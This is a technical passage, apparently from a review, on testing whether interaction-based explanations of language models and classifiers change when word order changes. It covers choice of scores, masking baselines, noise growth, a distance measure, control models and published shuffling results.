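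The problem with raw logits is that they can contain interactions that don't affect the prediction, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits avoids both problems if there is an obvious competitor. *SPEX* (2025), which extends interaction explanations to longer inputs, uses this difference for a true-or-false question. Its score is the log probability of "True" minus that of "False", which equals the difference between their logits. In the three-category example, the difference between the logits of A and B gives word 1 an effect of −2 and the pair an effect of 0.

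A plain probability is the worst choice for this purpose. If two words each add 2 to the log odds of a two-way classifier that starts at even odds, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with either word and to 0.98 with both. The pair then has an effect of −0.28 only because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues define the score of a multi-token answer as the sum of the log odds of all its tokens, each computed with the preceding answer tokens visible. Those tokens stay visible when the prompt is masked, so the network can still predict the end of a familiar phrase from its beginning. Their experiments avoid this problem because they use only the first token.

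The target must also stay the same when the analyst rearranges the input. If the analyst reselects the most probable next token after the rearrangement, the two sets of effects may explain different predictions. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* deals with a similar problem when comparing two models on one prompt. It ranks all candidate tokens for each model, adds the two ranks, and explains the token with the lowest total for both models.

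### Which words to vary

Recent studies limit the number of masked states by varying about ten words and leaving the rest of the text visible. In *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues usually give two language models the first 30 words of a document and explain the score of the 31st. They randomly select ten meaningful words to vary and keep the other 20 visible in every run. They acknowledge that the effects then describe only how the network uses the selected words.

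Those effects also depend on the visible words. If $B$ is the set of words that always stay visible, the AND effect of a non-empty set $S$ becomes

$$I_B(S|x) = \sum_{T \subseteq B} I(S \cup T|x)$$

The effects on the right are the ones the analyst would get by treating every word as a variable. Each effect that involves both selected and visible words is added to the effect of its selected words alone. In "good, not bad", the toy network gives "bad" an effect of −1 and {not, bad} an effect of +2. If "not" always stays visible, "bad" has an effect of +1 and no interactions remain. The +1 is correct for this sentence, but an analyst who looked only for interactions would conclude that the network just adds up the effects of individual words.

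Keeping some words visible can even hide an order effect completely. In the earlier examples "not good, great" and "good, not great", "good" and "great" each add 1. If "not" is the only variable, unmasking it lowers the score from 2 to 0 in both texts. Both explanations therefore give "not" an effect of −2, although it flips a different word in each text. Making "good" a variable as well would reveal the difference.

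Words need to be chosen carefully because the usual selection rules favour those with obvious meaning. For film reviews, Chen, Lou and colleagues skip stop words, the common words that carry little meaning by themselves. A stop-word list that includes "not" would put the negation in the background, and words such as "by" and "to", which show who did what to whom, are usually put there too. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report that fewer than ten text segments are often enough to capture how a language model reaches its prediction. But a word-order test needs the words whose order is being tested, whether or not they have large effects in the original text.

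Formatting in the background can also change the measured effects. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin and colleagues vary the words of a multiple-choice question and its options but keep the surrounding template visible. In one example, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template moved the effect of {NOT, lay, eggs, dogs} from 0.52 to −0.06, while the effect of {lay, eggs} barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. A rearrangement that also alters capital letters or punctuation in the background could therefore change the effects for reasons that have little to do with word order.

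Short texts don't need a background. Chen, Lou and colleagues made every token a variable in 15-token film-review sentences, which requires 32,768 masked states per sentence, and closely reproduced a BERT model's scores.

Grouping words into phrases requires fewer runs of the network, but the analyst can then test only the order of the phrases, not the order of the words inside them. If "not bad" is treated as a single variable in "good, not bad", the toy network gives both "good" and "not bad" an effect of +1. Moving the whole phrase to the front changes neither effect, so the network wrongly appears to ignore word order.

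Using tokens as the variables is no better, because different language models divide words into tokens differently. Qin and colleagues point out that Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B keeps it whole. One model would then have an interaction inside a word that the other could not have. Masking all the tokens of a word together avoids this.

### The fitted split between AND and OR

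The usual mixture of AND and OR interactions adds a different kind of uncertainty, because the same scores can have several explanations. Chen, Lou and colleagues illustrate this with a function of five on-off variables:

$$f = x_1x_2x_3 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4 + (x_4 \text{ or } x_5)$$

The function has an obvious explanation with three AND interactions and one OR interaction, and another with six AND interactions, because "$x_4$ or $x_5$" equals $x_4 + x_5 - x_4x_5$. Both explanations match the function exactly on all 32 masked states.

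The ambiguity is large in practice. Chen, Lou and colleagues explained the same BERT models on the same sentences twice, starting the fitting procedure from different random values. They then compared the 100 largest interactions of each kind:

| Model | AND interactions found in both runs | OR interactions found in both runs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

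Neither the network nor the word order had changed. An analyst who fitted the original and rearranged sentences once each could see a similar difference and mistake it for an effect of word order.

Chen, Lou and colleagues attribute the disagreement to local minima, solutions that no small adjustment can improve. But the quantity they minimise is a sum of absolute values of linear expressions, so it is convex, and every local minimum has the same, lowest possible total. Two runs can therefore disagree only if several solutions tie for the lowest total or at least one run stops too early. Ties are unavoidable for single words. In a one-word set, "all words are unmasked" and "at least one word is unmasked" mean the same thing, so the fit can divide that word's effect between AND and OR in any proportion without changing the total. Adding the AND and OR parts before comparing runs removes this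 tie, though ties among larger sets may remain.

The same paper also introduces a fitting method for finding interactions shared by several networks. For each set of words, it puts most of the penalty on the largest effect in any of the networks, so if a set is important in one network, including it in the others adds little to the penalty. On one example sentence, this raised the number of shared interactions among the top 50 from 16 to 25. Fitting an original and a rearranged sentence together in this way would favour solutions in which the two agree, which could hide the difference the analyst is looking for.

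Using only AND interactions is simpler, because the scores determine every effect. The list of effects is longer, but comparing two word orders doesn't require a short list. Small errors in the scores can also add up in large sets.

### Baseline values

Masking in place requires a baseline value, and a poor one can turn a simple interaction into several. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, give the example

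$$f = w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3), \quad x_p = 3,\ x_q = 4$$

Here 2 and 3 are the natural baseline values, because setting either variable to its baseline makes the function zero. With these baselines, the only nonzero effect is $w$, for the pair. If the analyst uses 1 as the baseline for both variables instead, the empty set has an effect of $2w$, the single variables have effects of $-4w$ and $-3w$, and the pair has an effect of $6w$. These four effects still add up to $w$. In a product of this kind, $m$ wrong baseline values can turn one interaction into as many as $2^m$.

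For images, Ren, Zhou and colleagues measured how much of the original interactions remained after masking and how much the masking added. Lower numbers are better:

| Baseline value | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values predicted from the visible part | 0.38 | 0.40 |
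| Learned values | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The learned values did best, which is unsurprising because Ren, Zhou and colleagues designed them to remove existing interactions without adding new ones. The rest of the ranking depends on the data. Zero was the worst choice for digits and the average was the worst for photographs, yet Li and Zhang later used zero for digits and the average for photographs of faces and birds. Blurring leaves large shapes visible, and a group of black patches can form a new edge, just as moved patches can create seams.

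For text, studies use the embedding of a mask token, an unknown-word token or some other fixed vector as the baseline. There seems to be no comparable measurement of how this choice changes the interaction effects of language models, so an analyst should repeat at least part of a test with a second baseline.

If every masked position gets the same baseline, rearranging the input does not change an order-blind network's effects, even if the baseline is a poor one. A baseline that varies by position can create an order effect in the same network. For photographs, Li and Zhang use a separate average for each position. If the analyst moves a patch from the sky to the ground, masking it inserts the average for the ground instead of the average for the sky, so even an order-blind network could give different scores. Learning new baseline values for the rearranged input would cause the same problem.

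### The settings of a recent study

Zhang, Ren and Lou apply the method to three kinds of data, with these settings:

| | Text | Images | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input variables | 10 words or phrases, picked by hand | The 10 most active of 25 blocks | 9 labelled parts of a motorbike |
| Masking | A baseline embedding replaces each token | A fixed vector replaces the features in an early layer | The part's points move to the centre of the cloud |
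| Always visible | The rest of the prompt | The other 15 blocks | Nothing |
| Score | Log odds of the next token | Log odds of the correct category | Log odds of the correct category |

For all three, they fit AND and OR interactions together, with the 2% tolerance. Some of these settings don't suit a test of order, because they were designed to find short explanations.

The text settings keep every word in position, which is right for such a test. But using hand-picked phrases hides the order of the words within them. The log odds and the fitted split can also both change, for the reasons above.

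The image settings use the same baseline vector at every position, so moving a block does not change the baseline used to mask it. Masking at the early layer is more of a problem, because the features there already combine information from neighbouring pixels. In ResNet-18, one of the image classifiers tested, each block covers about 40 by 40 pixels, while a single feature in that layer draws on 43 by 43 pixels. Masking a block therefore leaves traces of its contents in the features of the surrounding blocks. Masking patches of the image itself would remove those traces but create visible edges.

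The 15 blocks need not stay visible. In a separate check of how the scores rise as more of the image becomes visible, Zhang, Ren and Lou pair neighbouring blocks, covering the whole grid with 13 variables and 8,192 masked states. The same pairing would work for a test of arrangement, although it could not detect the effect of swapping the two blocks within a pair.

### Recommended settings

For a first test of whether word order changes the interaction effects, these settings avoid most of the problems:

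| Choice | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removing words | Mask in place | Deletion creates new neighbours and changes the length |
| Score | The difference between two logits if there is a clear competitor, otherwise the target's raw logit | Log odds can add interactions through the competitors |
| Target | The same single token or category before and after | A new target would mean explaining a different prediction |
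| Variables | Every word of a short text, one variable per word | Visible words and phrases can hide an order effect |
| Longer texts | The words that move, plus any negations and function words whose role depends on them | These are the words through which order is most likely to act |
| Interactions | AND only | The scores determine the effects, so the fit cannot cause a difference |
| Baseline | One value for all positions, then a second value as a check | Baselines that vary by position can create a false order effect |

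An analyst who wants results comparable with published work can also compute the log odds from the same runs, since the network produces all its logits at once. Fitting AND and OR interactions to those scores needs no further runs, but the analyst should fit the original text at least twice from different starting values to measure how much the effects change when the word order stays the same.

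## Testing whether word order changes the interaction effects

The word-order test computes the interaction effects of a text, rearranges its words, computes the effects again and compares the two results word for word. With the settings recommended above, it has five steps:

1. Choose two grammatical sentences that contain the same words in different orders, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".
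2. Match each word in the first sentence to an occurrence of the same word in the second.
3. Run the network on every masked state of both sentences. Ten words give 1,024 masked states per sentence.
4. Compute the AND effect of every set of words in each sentence.
5. Compare the effect of each set in the first sentence with the effect of the matching set in the second, and summarise the differences in one number.

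No published study seems to run this test on AND and OR interactions. The nearest precedent is *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, which recomputes the effects after changing the template around a question but leaves the question itself unchanged. Qin and colleagues also reordered instructions in prompts from Dolly-15k, a collection of open-ended tasks. They did this to check that their conclusions about model size and training hold under larger edits, not to test whether the models use word order.

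### Choosing the sentences

Ordinary text is a poor source of pairs. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) found that the words of a sentence can rarely be rearranged to carry substantially different information. Even if a network reads word order, its output might therefore change very little when the words of a film review are rearranged. The analyst has to write pairs whose meaning depends on word order, and choose a score that should depend on it too. For the dog and the man, the analyst could add "The victim was the" after each sentence, keep those words visible throughout, and define the score as the logit for "man" as the next word minus the logit for "dog".

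Random shuffling is easier but usually produces ungrammatical text. If the effects change, the network is sensitive to word order, but it may only be reacting to the garbled sentence. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) also tried swapping two random nouns, which preserves the syntax but can produce nonsense, as in their example "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" Swapping nouns that make sense in both places avoids this problem.

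It helps to include some pairs whose word order differs but whose meaning is the same, such as "yesterday the dog bit the man" and "the dog bit the man yesterday". *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that similarity between language models' sentence representations followed syntax and not who acted on whom. The same could be true of interaction effects. If moving "yesterday" changes them as much as swapping "the dog" and "the man", the network uses position in some way, but the test has not shown that it represents who bit whom.

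The analyst should move whole words, not individual tokens. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found that this choice had affected earlier experiments on shuffled text, because shuffling words before splitting them into tokens keeps each word's tokens together, and models can learn about local order from them. A word can also split into different tokens when it moves to the start of a text, where it gains a capital letter or loses the space before it. Putting the same opening phrase before both sentences avoids this. The final punctuation should also stay in place.

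### Matching repeated words

"The dog bit the man" contains "the" twice, so there are two ways to match its words to those of "the man bit the dog". The analyst can match the first "the" to the first and the second to the second, or match each "the" to the one before the same noun.

The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a network adds 1 to the score when "the" comes directly before "dog", and does nothing else. The pair {the, dog} has an effect of 1 in both sentences, but it involves the first "the" in one and the second "the" in the other. If the analyst matches each "the" by its position, every nonzero effect seems to have changed. If the analyst matches each "the" by the noun it precedes, no effect has changed. Matching by noun is the sensible choice, since the swap moved the phrase "the dog" as a whole.

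For an order-blind network, both matchings give the same result because two copies of a word contribute equally to any set of other words. By the symmetry axiom that Li and Zhang list, such input variables have equal effects in combination with the others. A bad matching therefore can't make an order-blind network look sensitive to order, but it can exaggerate how sensitive another network is. To be cautious, the analyst can try every matching and report the smallest difference, which needs no extra runs of the network, or use sentences without repeated words, such as "dogs chased cats".

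### The distance between two sets of effects

Let $x$ be the first sentence, $x^\pi$ the rearranged one and $\pi S$ the set of positions where the words of $S$ now stand. The distance is

$$D = \frac{\sum_{S \neq \emptyset} |I(S|x) - I(\pi S|x^\pi)|}{\sum_{S \neq \emptyset} \left(|I(S|x)| + |I(\pi S|x^\pi)|\right)}$$

The empty set is left out because its effect is the score of the fully masked input, which is the same for both sentences. For the toy network, in which "not" flips the word right after it, the calculation is:

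| Set | Effect in "good, not bad" | Effect in "bad, not good" | Absolute difference | Sum of absolute effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {good} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| {bad} | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| {not, good} | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| {not, bad} | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | 4 | 8 |

So $D = 4/8 = 0.5$. The distance is 0 if every effect stays the same, and 1 if no set has effects with the same sign in both sentences. It cannot exceed 1, because the difference between two numbers is never larger than the sum of their absolute values.

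This distance is a rescaled version of an existing measure, the Jaccard similarity $J$ that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* to compare average effects on training and test data. They separate the positive and negative effects, then divide the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. The distance $D$ equals $(1-J)/(1+J)$. In the toy example, the smaller values add up to 2 and the larger ones to 6, so $J$ is 1/3 and $D$ is again 0.5.

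This ratio can be misleading on its own, so the analyst should also report the total difference, here 4. If both sentences also contained "great", with an effect of 5, the distance would fall to 4/18, or 0.22, even though the effects involving "not" would be unchanged. If all the effects in one order are zero, as in the earlier example of the hats and the bag, the distance is 1 even if the effects in the other order are tiny.

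### Three controls with known answers

Before testing a real network, the analyst should run the same code on models whose answers are known:

| Control | Effects of sets of two or more words | Distance after rearrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bag-of-words classifier | None | 0 |
| Bidirectional transformer without position information | Usually many | 0 |
| The toy network with "not" | {not, bad} or {not, good} | 0.5 for the two toy sentences |

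The linear classifier can be as simple as Jurafsky and Martin's film-review classifier. With the log odds as the score, each word's effect should equal its fixed weight in any word order, and every larger set of words should have an effect of zero. If larger sets do have effects, the analyst may have used probabilities instead of log odds, or masked the words incorrectly.

This control can't reveal problems that arise only when words interact. Detecting those requires a network that is nonlinear but still ignores word order. A bidirectional transformer, such as BERT, computes each word's new representation from a weighted average over all the words in the input. If its position information is removed, the weights depend only on what the words are, so reordering the words only reorders their representations. An output based on the average of those representations therefore stays the same.

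Ravishankar and colleagues tested a version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, that had been trained without position embeddings, the vectors that encode each word's position. They describe such models as resembling "heavily overparameterised bags-of-words". A simple classifier using this version's representations could identify which of two words came first only 50 to 53% of the time, close to chance. With the ordinary RoBERTa, it was right 80 to 82% of the time.

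The control ignores word order because of its architecture, so it doesn't have to classify well or even be trained. If the network under test is a BERT classifier, the analyst can make the control by replacing all the position embeddings with a single vector. This control has the same size and runs on the same software as the real network, and its distance should be zero apart from rounding.

Training a model on shuffled text does not remove its position information. Ravishankar and colleagues also examined a RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words, which still had position embeddings and had learned to use them. The same simple classifier reached 65 to 72% with that model.

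### Why a causal model will not do

Most large language models are causal, meaning that they process each word using only that word and the words before it. They therefore remain sensitive to word order even if their position embeddings are removed.

A small calculation shows why. Take three words with values $a$, $b$ and $c$, and let each layer replace a word's value with the plain average of the values it can see. After one layer, the three positions hold $a$, $(a+b)/2$ and $(a+b+c)/3$. The last position still treats the words equally. After a second layer it holds

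$$\frac{1}{3}\left(a + \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{a+b+c}{3}\right) = \frac{11a + 5b + 2c}{18}$$

The first word now counts more than twice as much as the second, because its value also reaches the last position through the words in between. Swapping the first two words therefore changes the result, even though this model has no position embeddings and has not been trained.

Real models behave similarly. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that position can be recovered from a causal transformer with random, untrained weights, even when its inputs are random vectors. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained causal models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and no position embeddings. The largest predicted text almost as well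 as a model with learned embeddings, with a perplexity (a measure of error) of 13.10 against 13.05. When they shuffled the words before a chosen token, the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11.

Haviv and colleagues also removed the position information from a bidirectional model that fills in missing words. Its perplexity was 147, compared with about 4 for the versions with position information. An analyst who used a causal model as the order-blind control would probably find a large distance and wrongly suspect a bug.

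### How noise grows with the size of a set

The effect of a set of $k$ words adds and subtracts $2^k$ scores, and each score may contain a small error. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, their variances add up whatever the signs, so the error in the effect has a variance of $2^k\sigma^2$. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* includes a proof. The standard deviation therefore grows by a factor of $2^{k/2}$:

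| Words in the set | Scores combined | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4σ |
| 2 | 4 | 2σ |
| 3 | 8 | 2.8σ |
| 5 | 32 | 5.7σ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32σ |

The distance then adds up the errors of all 1,023 non-empty sets. Suppose an order-blind network has effects that total 4 in absolute value in each order, like the toy network's, and its outputs have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.001. The expected total difference is about 7.6, all from noise, and the distance is about 0.4 instead of 0. If the noise were much larger than the effects, the distance would be about 0.71. A distance of 0.7 may therefore look like strong evidence of sensitivity to word order when noise alone could produce it.

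Some error is unavoidable because computers round their sums. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how this rounding produces different scores for the same input when a graphics processor adds numbers in a different order. Rearranging a sentence can also change the order of the additions, so even a transformer that ignores word order entirely may return slightly different scores.

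Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these errors in *Beyond Reproducibility* by running the same prompts 50 times on four language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Most token probabilities hardly changed, but about 1% had a range of 5 percentage points. If a token's probability is near one half, that range is about 0.2 in log odds, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.04 if the errors are normally distributed. At size ten, the standard deviation grows to about 1.4, more than three times the 0.41 that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report for "laws", "of" and "motion".

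Scores can also vary when probabilities are stable. Fu and colleagues found that probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely changed between runs, while the corresponding logits varied about as much as any others.

### Reducing the noise

The simplest remedy is to leave out the large sets. With sets of at most three words, the noise in the example above produces a distance of about 0.06 instead of 0.4. The test also needs fewer model evaluations, because a set's effect depends only on the masked states whose visible words all belong to that set. For ten words, it needs only the 176 masked states with at most three visible words, rather than all 1,024.

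Leaving out the large sets may not matter much. In the paper where they proved an early version of sparsity, Ren and colleagues found that large sets usually had effects near zero in three language models. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* reports that interactions shared by two language models tend to involve few tokens, while those they don't share often involve more tokens and resemble noise. Some of this disagreement between models may come from the arithmetic alone, since errors grow with the size of the set.

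A test limited to small sets uses only masked states in which most words are placeholders. A network could ignore word order in such fragments but use it in complete sentences. To check for this, the analyst can run the network on the 176 states that mask at most three words and compare the scores directly. The same states determine the pure OR effects of all sets of up to three words.

Using 32-bit arithmetic also helps, because it reduces both rounding error and the differences between runs. The models that Fu and colleagues tested ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can store values between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. If the software stores logits in this format, rounding alone could hide the effects of large sets. Averaging repeated runs would not remove this error, because it would be the same each time.

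The batch size, the number of inputs the processor handles at once, should stay the same for both sentences. Fu and colleagues found that the variation increased as they raised the batch size from 2 to 16.

Averaging several runs reduces the remaining random error, but slowly. Four runs halve it, and cancelling the 32-fold growth at size ten would take 1,024 runs of every masked state. Repeat runs are more useful for measuring the noise. The analyst can run the original sentence twice, in different batches, and compute the distance between the two runs. This repeat distance shows how large a value can arise without any rearrangement.

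The states that mask both swapped words provide a further check. In a ten-word text, these 256 states are identical in the two versions, so the effects of all sets containing neither word must also be identical, apart from noise. If these effects differ by more than they do between repeat runs, there is an error in the code or the baseline values.

*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* removes small errors by fitting an error term for every masked state, but here that would bring back the unstable split between AND and OR effects. It is safer to ignore small effects, and several studies use a cut-off of 5% of the largest effect. When comparing two sentences, a set of words should count if its effect passes the cut-off in either sentence. Otherwise, the test could miss an interaction that appears only after the words are reordered.

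### Comparing word order with trivial edits

A distance above the noise shows that a network is sensitive to word order, but not that word order is especially important, because the effects might change just as much after an edit that shouldn't matter.

Qin and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real possibility. They gave 50 open-weight language models multiple-choice questions in five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. For each important interaction, they divided the change in its effect between two templates by the average size of the two effects, which gives a number from 0 to 2. The average ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. For comparison, two unrelated sets of normally distributed effects would average about 1.44 if all interactions were included, not just the important ones.

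These numbers probably overstate how much the networks themselves changed. Qin and colleagues fitted AND and OR interactions together, and that fit can give different results even when the input stays the same. Their measure also weights small and large interactions equally, so it can't be converted into the distance used here. The numbers are still a good reason to measure the effect of trivial edits with the same distance and settings.

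One useful edit is to add a neutral token before the sentence, which shifts every word's position but keeps the order the same. Another is to change the formatting of the surrounding prompt. If swapping "dog" and "man" produces a distance of 0.3 and these trivial edits also produce 0.3, the network is sensitive to word order but may be just as sensitive to edits that keep the order the same.

### How many runs the test needs

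Testing one ten-word pair, with a repeat of the original sentence, takes 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 masked inputs. A hundred pairs take 307,200, or 52,800 if the analyst only uses sets of up to three words. Computing the effects from the scores takes almost no extra compute.

For longer texts, Qin and colleagues point to SPEX and the related ProxySPEX, which estimate the important interactions without running the model on every masked state. Both methods rely on the effects being sparse, and their estimation errors could differ between the two word orders, so they are better suited to following up a result on short sentences than to establishing it.

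One reliable change shows that a network is sensitive to word order, but finding no change in a sample can't prove that it ignores order. If 100 randomly chosen pairs of some type show no change, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all such pairs would show one. This applies only to the type of pair tested and to changes large enough to distinguish from noise.

### What the effects add to the scores

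The AND effects are unchanged exactly when the scores on all masked states are unchanged, so comparing those scores directly would reveal any change the test could detect. The direct comparison is also less noisy, because the difference between two scores has an error of only $\sqrt{2}\sigma$, however many words are visible. The analyst should therefore compare the scores first to find out whether word order matters at all.

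The effects help find where the change comes from. Suppose "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" each come with seven more words that stay in place and have no effect on the toy network. The scores then differ in 384 of the 1,024 masked states, all those that include "not" and at least one of the two adjectives, but only two effects differ, those of {not, good} and {not, bad}.

Scores for single words are less informative. Pham and colleagues used LIME, which assigns one number to each word, to compare word importance before and after shuffling, and summarised the results as the average absolute value per word. This average can stay the same even when the total score reverses. For example, the Shapley values of "good", "not" and "bad" are 1, 1 and 0 in "good, not bad", and 0, −1 and −1 in "bad, not good". The average absolute value is 2/3 in both phrases, but the total score is 2 in the first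 and −2 in the second.

The effect of {not, bad} would change whether the network requires the two words to be adjacent or only requires "not" to come somewhere before "bad", so the change doesn't show which rule the network uses. With a third order, "not good, bad", the effect is 0 if the words have to be adjacent and 2 if "not" only has to come first.

### Reading the results

The result for the tested network can be interpreted only if the controls pass. If the transformer without position information has a distance above zero, the analyst should repeat the test in 32-bit arithmetic. The distance will shrink if it was caused by rounding, but will remain if it was caused by a baseline that varies with position.

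| Measurement | Order-blind network | Order-sensitive network | Faulty set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance for the two order-blind controls | Zero, apart from rounding | Zero, apart from rounding | Clearly above zero, even in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Distance for the toy network on its two sentences | 0.5 | 0.5 | Any other value |
| Effects of sets whose words all stayed in place | Same, within noise | Same, within noise | Different |
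| Scores of the tested network on matching masked states | Same, within noise, for every pair | Different for at least some pairs | No conclusion possible |
| Distance for the tested network | No larger than the repeat distance | Larger than the repeat distance for at least some pairs | No conclusion possible |
| Score of the tested network on the complete sentence | Same, within noise | May or may not change | No conclusion possible |

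## What language models show when words or their context change

Two kinds of experiment help assess the criticism that interaction-based explanations are bag-of-words models. Researchers rearrange a text and record the network's output to test whether the network uses word order. They also keep a set of words the same and change the text around them to test whether the interaction weights are fixed.

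### Classifiers that tolerate shuffled sentences

Pham and colleagues tested classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three small bidirectional transformers, on six yes-or-no tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They kept only examples that the classifiers had got right, in equal numbers of each answer, so that guessing would score 50%. Then they rearranged one sentence in each example and ran the classifiers again:

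| Task | Question for the classifier | Still correct after a full shuffle | Still correct after swapping two nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| RTE | Does one text imply the other? | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| MRPC | Are two sentences paraphrases? | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | Is the film review positive? | 84.0% | 97.8% |
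| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 94.3% |

The results support a weaker conclusion than Pham and colleagues' claim that most of these classifiers behave much like bag-of-words models. An order-blind classifier would score 100% in both columns, because shuffling can't change its output, so the classifiers for all six tasks use word order at least some of the time. Measured against the 50% chance baseline, shuffling removed about half of the above-chance accuracy on RTE, which is a lot for a supposedly order-blind classifier, and about a fifth on QNLI.

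The same paper reports that on four of the six tasks, shuffling barely changed the importance of individual words, as measured with LIME. But the researchers measured this on 100 examples per task, all chosen from those the classifier still got right after five different shuffles. Leaving out the examples where shuffling changed the answer makes word importance more likely to look stable.

### Information in the order and dependence on it

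A text's word order may add little information even if a network depends on it heavily. Whitammer and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-2, an early causal language model, predict the next token from 50 tokens of context, with the order of the last seven hidden:

| Order of the last seven tokens | Next token predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| True order | 38.1% |
| All 5,040 orders, weighted by how probable GPT-2 finds each | 36.3% |
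| All 5,040 orders, weighted equally | 14.3% |

GPT-2 assigned the highest probability to the true order 83% of the time, which is why the second row is so close to the first. The unordered tokens therefore contain nearly all the information needed for the prediction. But GPT-2's accuracy falls by more than half when the orders are weighted equally, so an interaction-based explanation of its next-token scores should change substantially after a random shuffle.

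BERT shows a similar pattern. On MNLI, another GLUE task about whether one text implies another, its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 65.5% when Whitammer and colleagues shuffled the words. They then used GPT-2 to search for a likely order for the shuffled words, without access to the original order, and accuracy recovered to 79.4%.

Other experiments shuffled the training text instead. In 2021, Koustuv Sinha and colleagues found that a RoBERTa trained on shuffled sentences did almost as well on GLUE as the ordinary version, which seemed to suggest that word order was unimportant. Ravishankar and colleagues showed that such models still pick up information about order, partly because the shuffling kept each word's tokens together. They also identified two subtler sources. Short sentences often keep some of their original word pairs after a random shuffle, and some words are more common in short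 sentences than in long ones, which links words to sentence boundaries.

They checked the second source with small models. When they shuffled tokens across the whole training corpus, the position embeddings showed no pattern. When they instead drew tokens at random, with different word frequencies for short and long sentences, part of the pattern returned.

GLUE was also a lenient test. The RoBERTa trained on shuffled text lost an average of 3.3 points on GLUE (excluding CoLA) but 8.1 points on a group of more context-sensitive tasks. One of these asks what the pronouns refer to in sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". A model can't tell who did the explaining from the words "Sid", "Mark" and "explained" alone, so it needs their order.

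### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most current language models are causal, so they are not order-blind by design, but they can still tolerate a surprising amount of shuffling. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, had three open-weight models write out their reasoning on a set of problems. They shuffled all the words of that reasoning, left the question intact and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy changed as follows:

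| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Programming (CodeElo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0% → 77.7% | 58.1% → 48.0% | 55.9% → 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% → 62.2% | 71.2% → 55.6% | 50.3% → 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-671B | 88.7% → 89.7% | 78.8% → 69.7% | 63.5% → 27.2% |

With no reasoning, the models got at most 4% of the mathematics problems right, so they were using the shuffled words. On the science questions, which are multiple choice, they got 36% to 47% right without reasoning. Shuffling removed 29% to 58% of the improvement that reasoning gave over that baseline.

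A likely explanation for the mathematics result is that the written reasoning usually contains the final answer, a whole number, so the model only has to find it. When Chen and colleagues masked the digits, accuracy fell to zero. Inserting a false answer three times as often as the true one made no difference, so the models don't seem to pick the most frequent candidate. A program is harder to recover from shuffled text because its meaning depends on how its parts are arranged.

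Chen and colleagues suggest that transformers process reasoning more like "*unordered* sets of symbolic constraints" than like proofs. This fits the results for two of the three models on mathematics, but for none on programming. They also write that shuffling whole lines lowers scores by less than half a percentage point in every domain, but their table shows OLMo's score on programming falling from 55.9% to 46.3%.

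Larger models can still tolerate shuffled words, as BERT did. DeepSeek lost no accuracy on mathematics but more than half its accuracy on programming, so it makes little sense to call a network order-blind without naming the task. An explanation of the same model could correctly show almost no effect of word order on one task and a large effect on another.

Models can also be sensitive to order where it shouldn't matter. *The Order Effect* (2025) reports that shuffling parts of an input almost always reduces accuracy. Even the strongest models tested did worse when a question's answer choices were reordered, although this doesn't change which choice is correct. Sensitivity to order is therefore not evidence that a model understands grammar.

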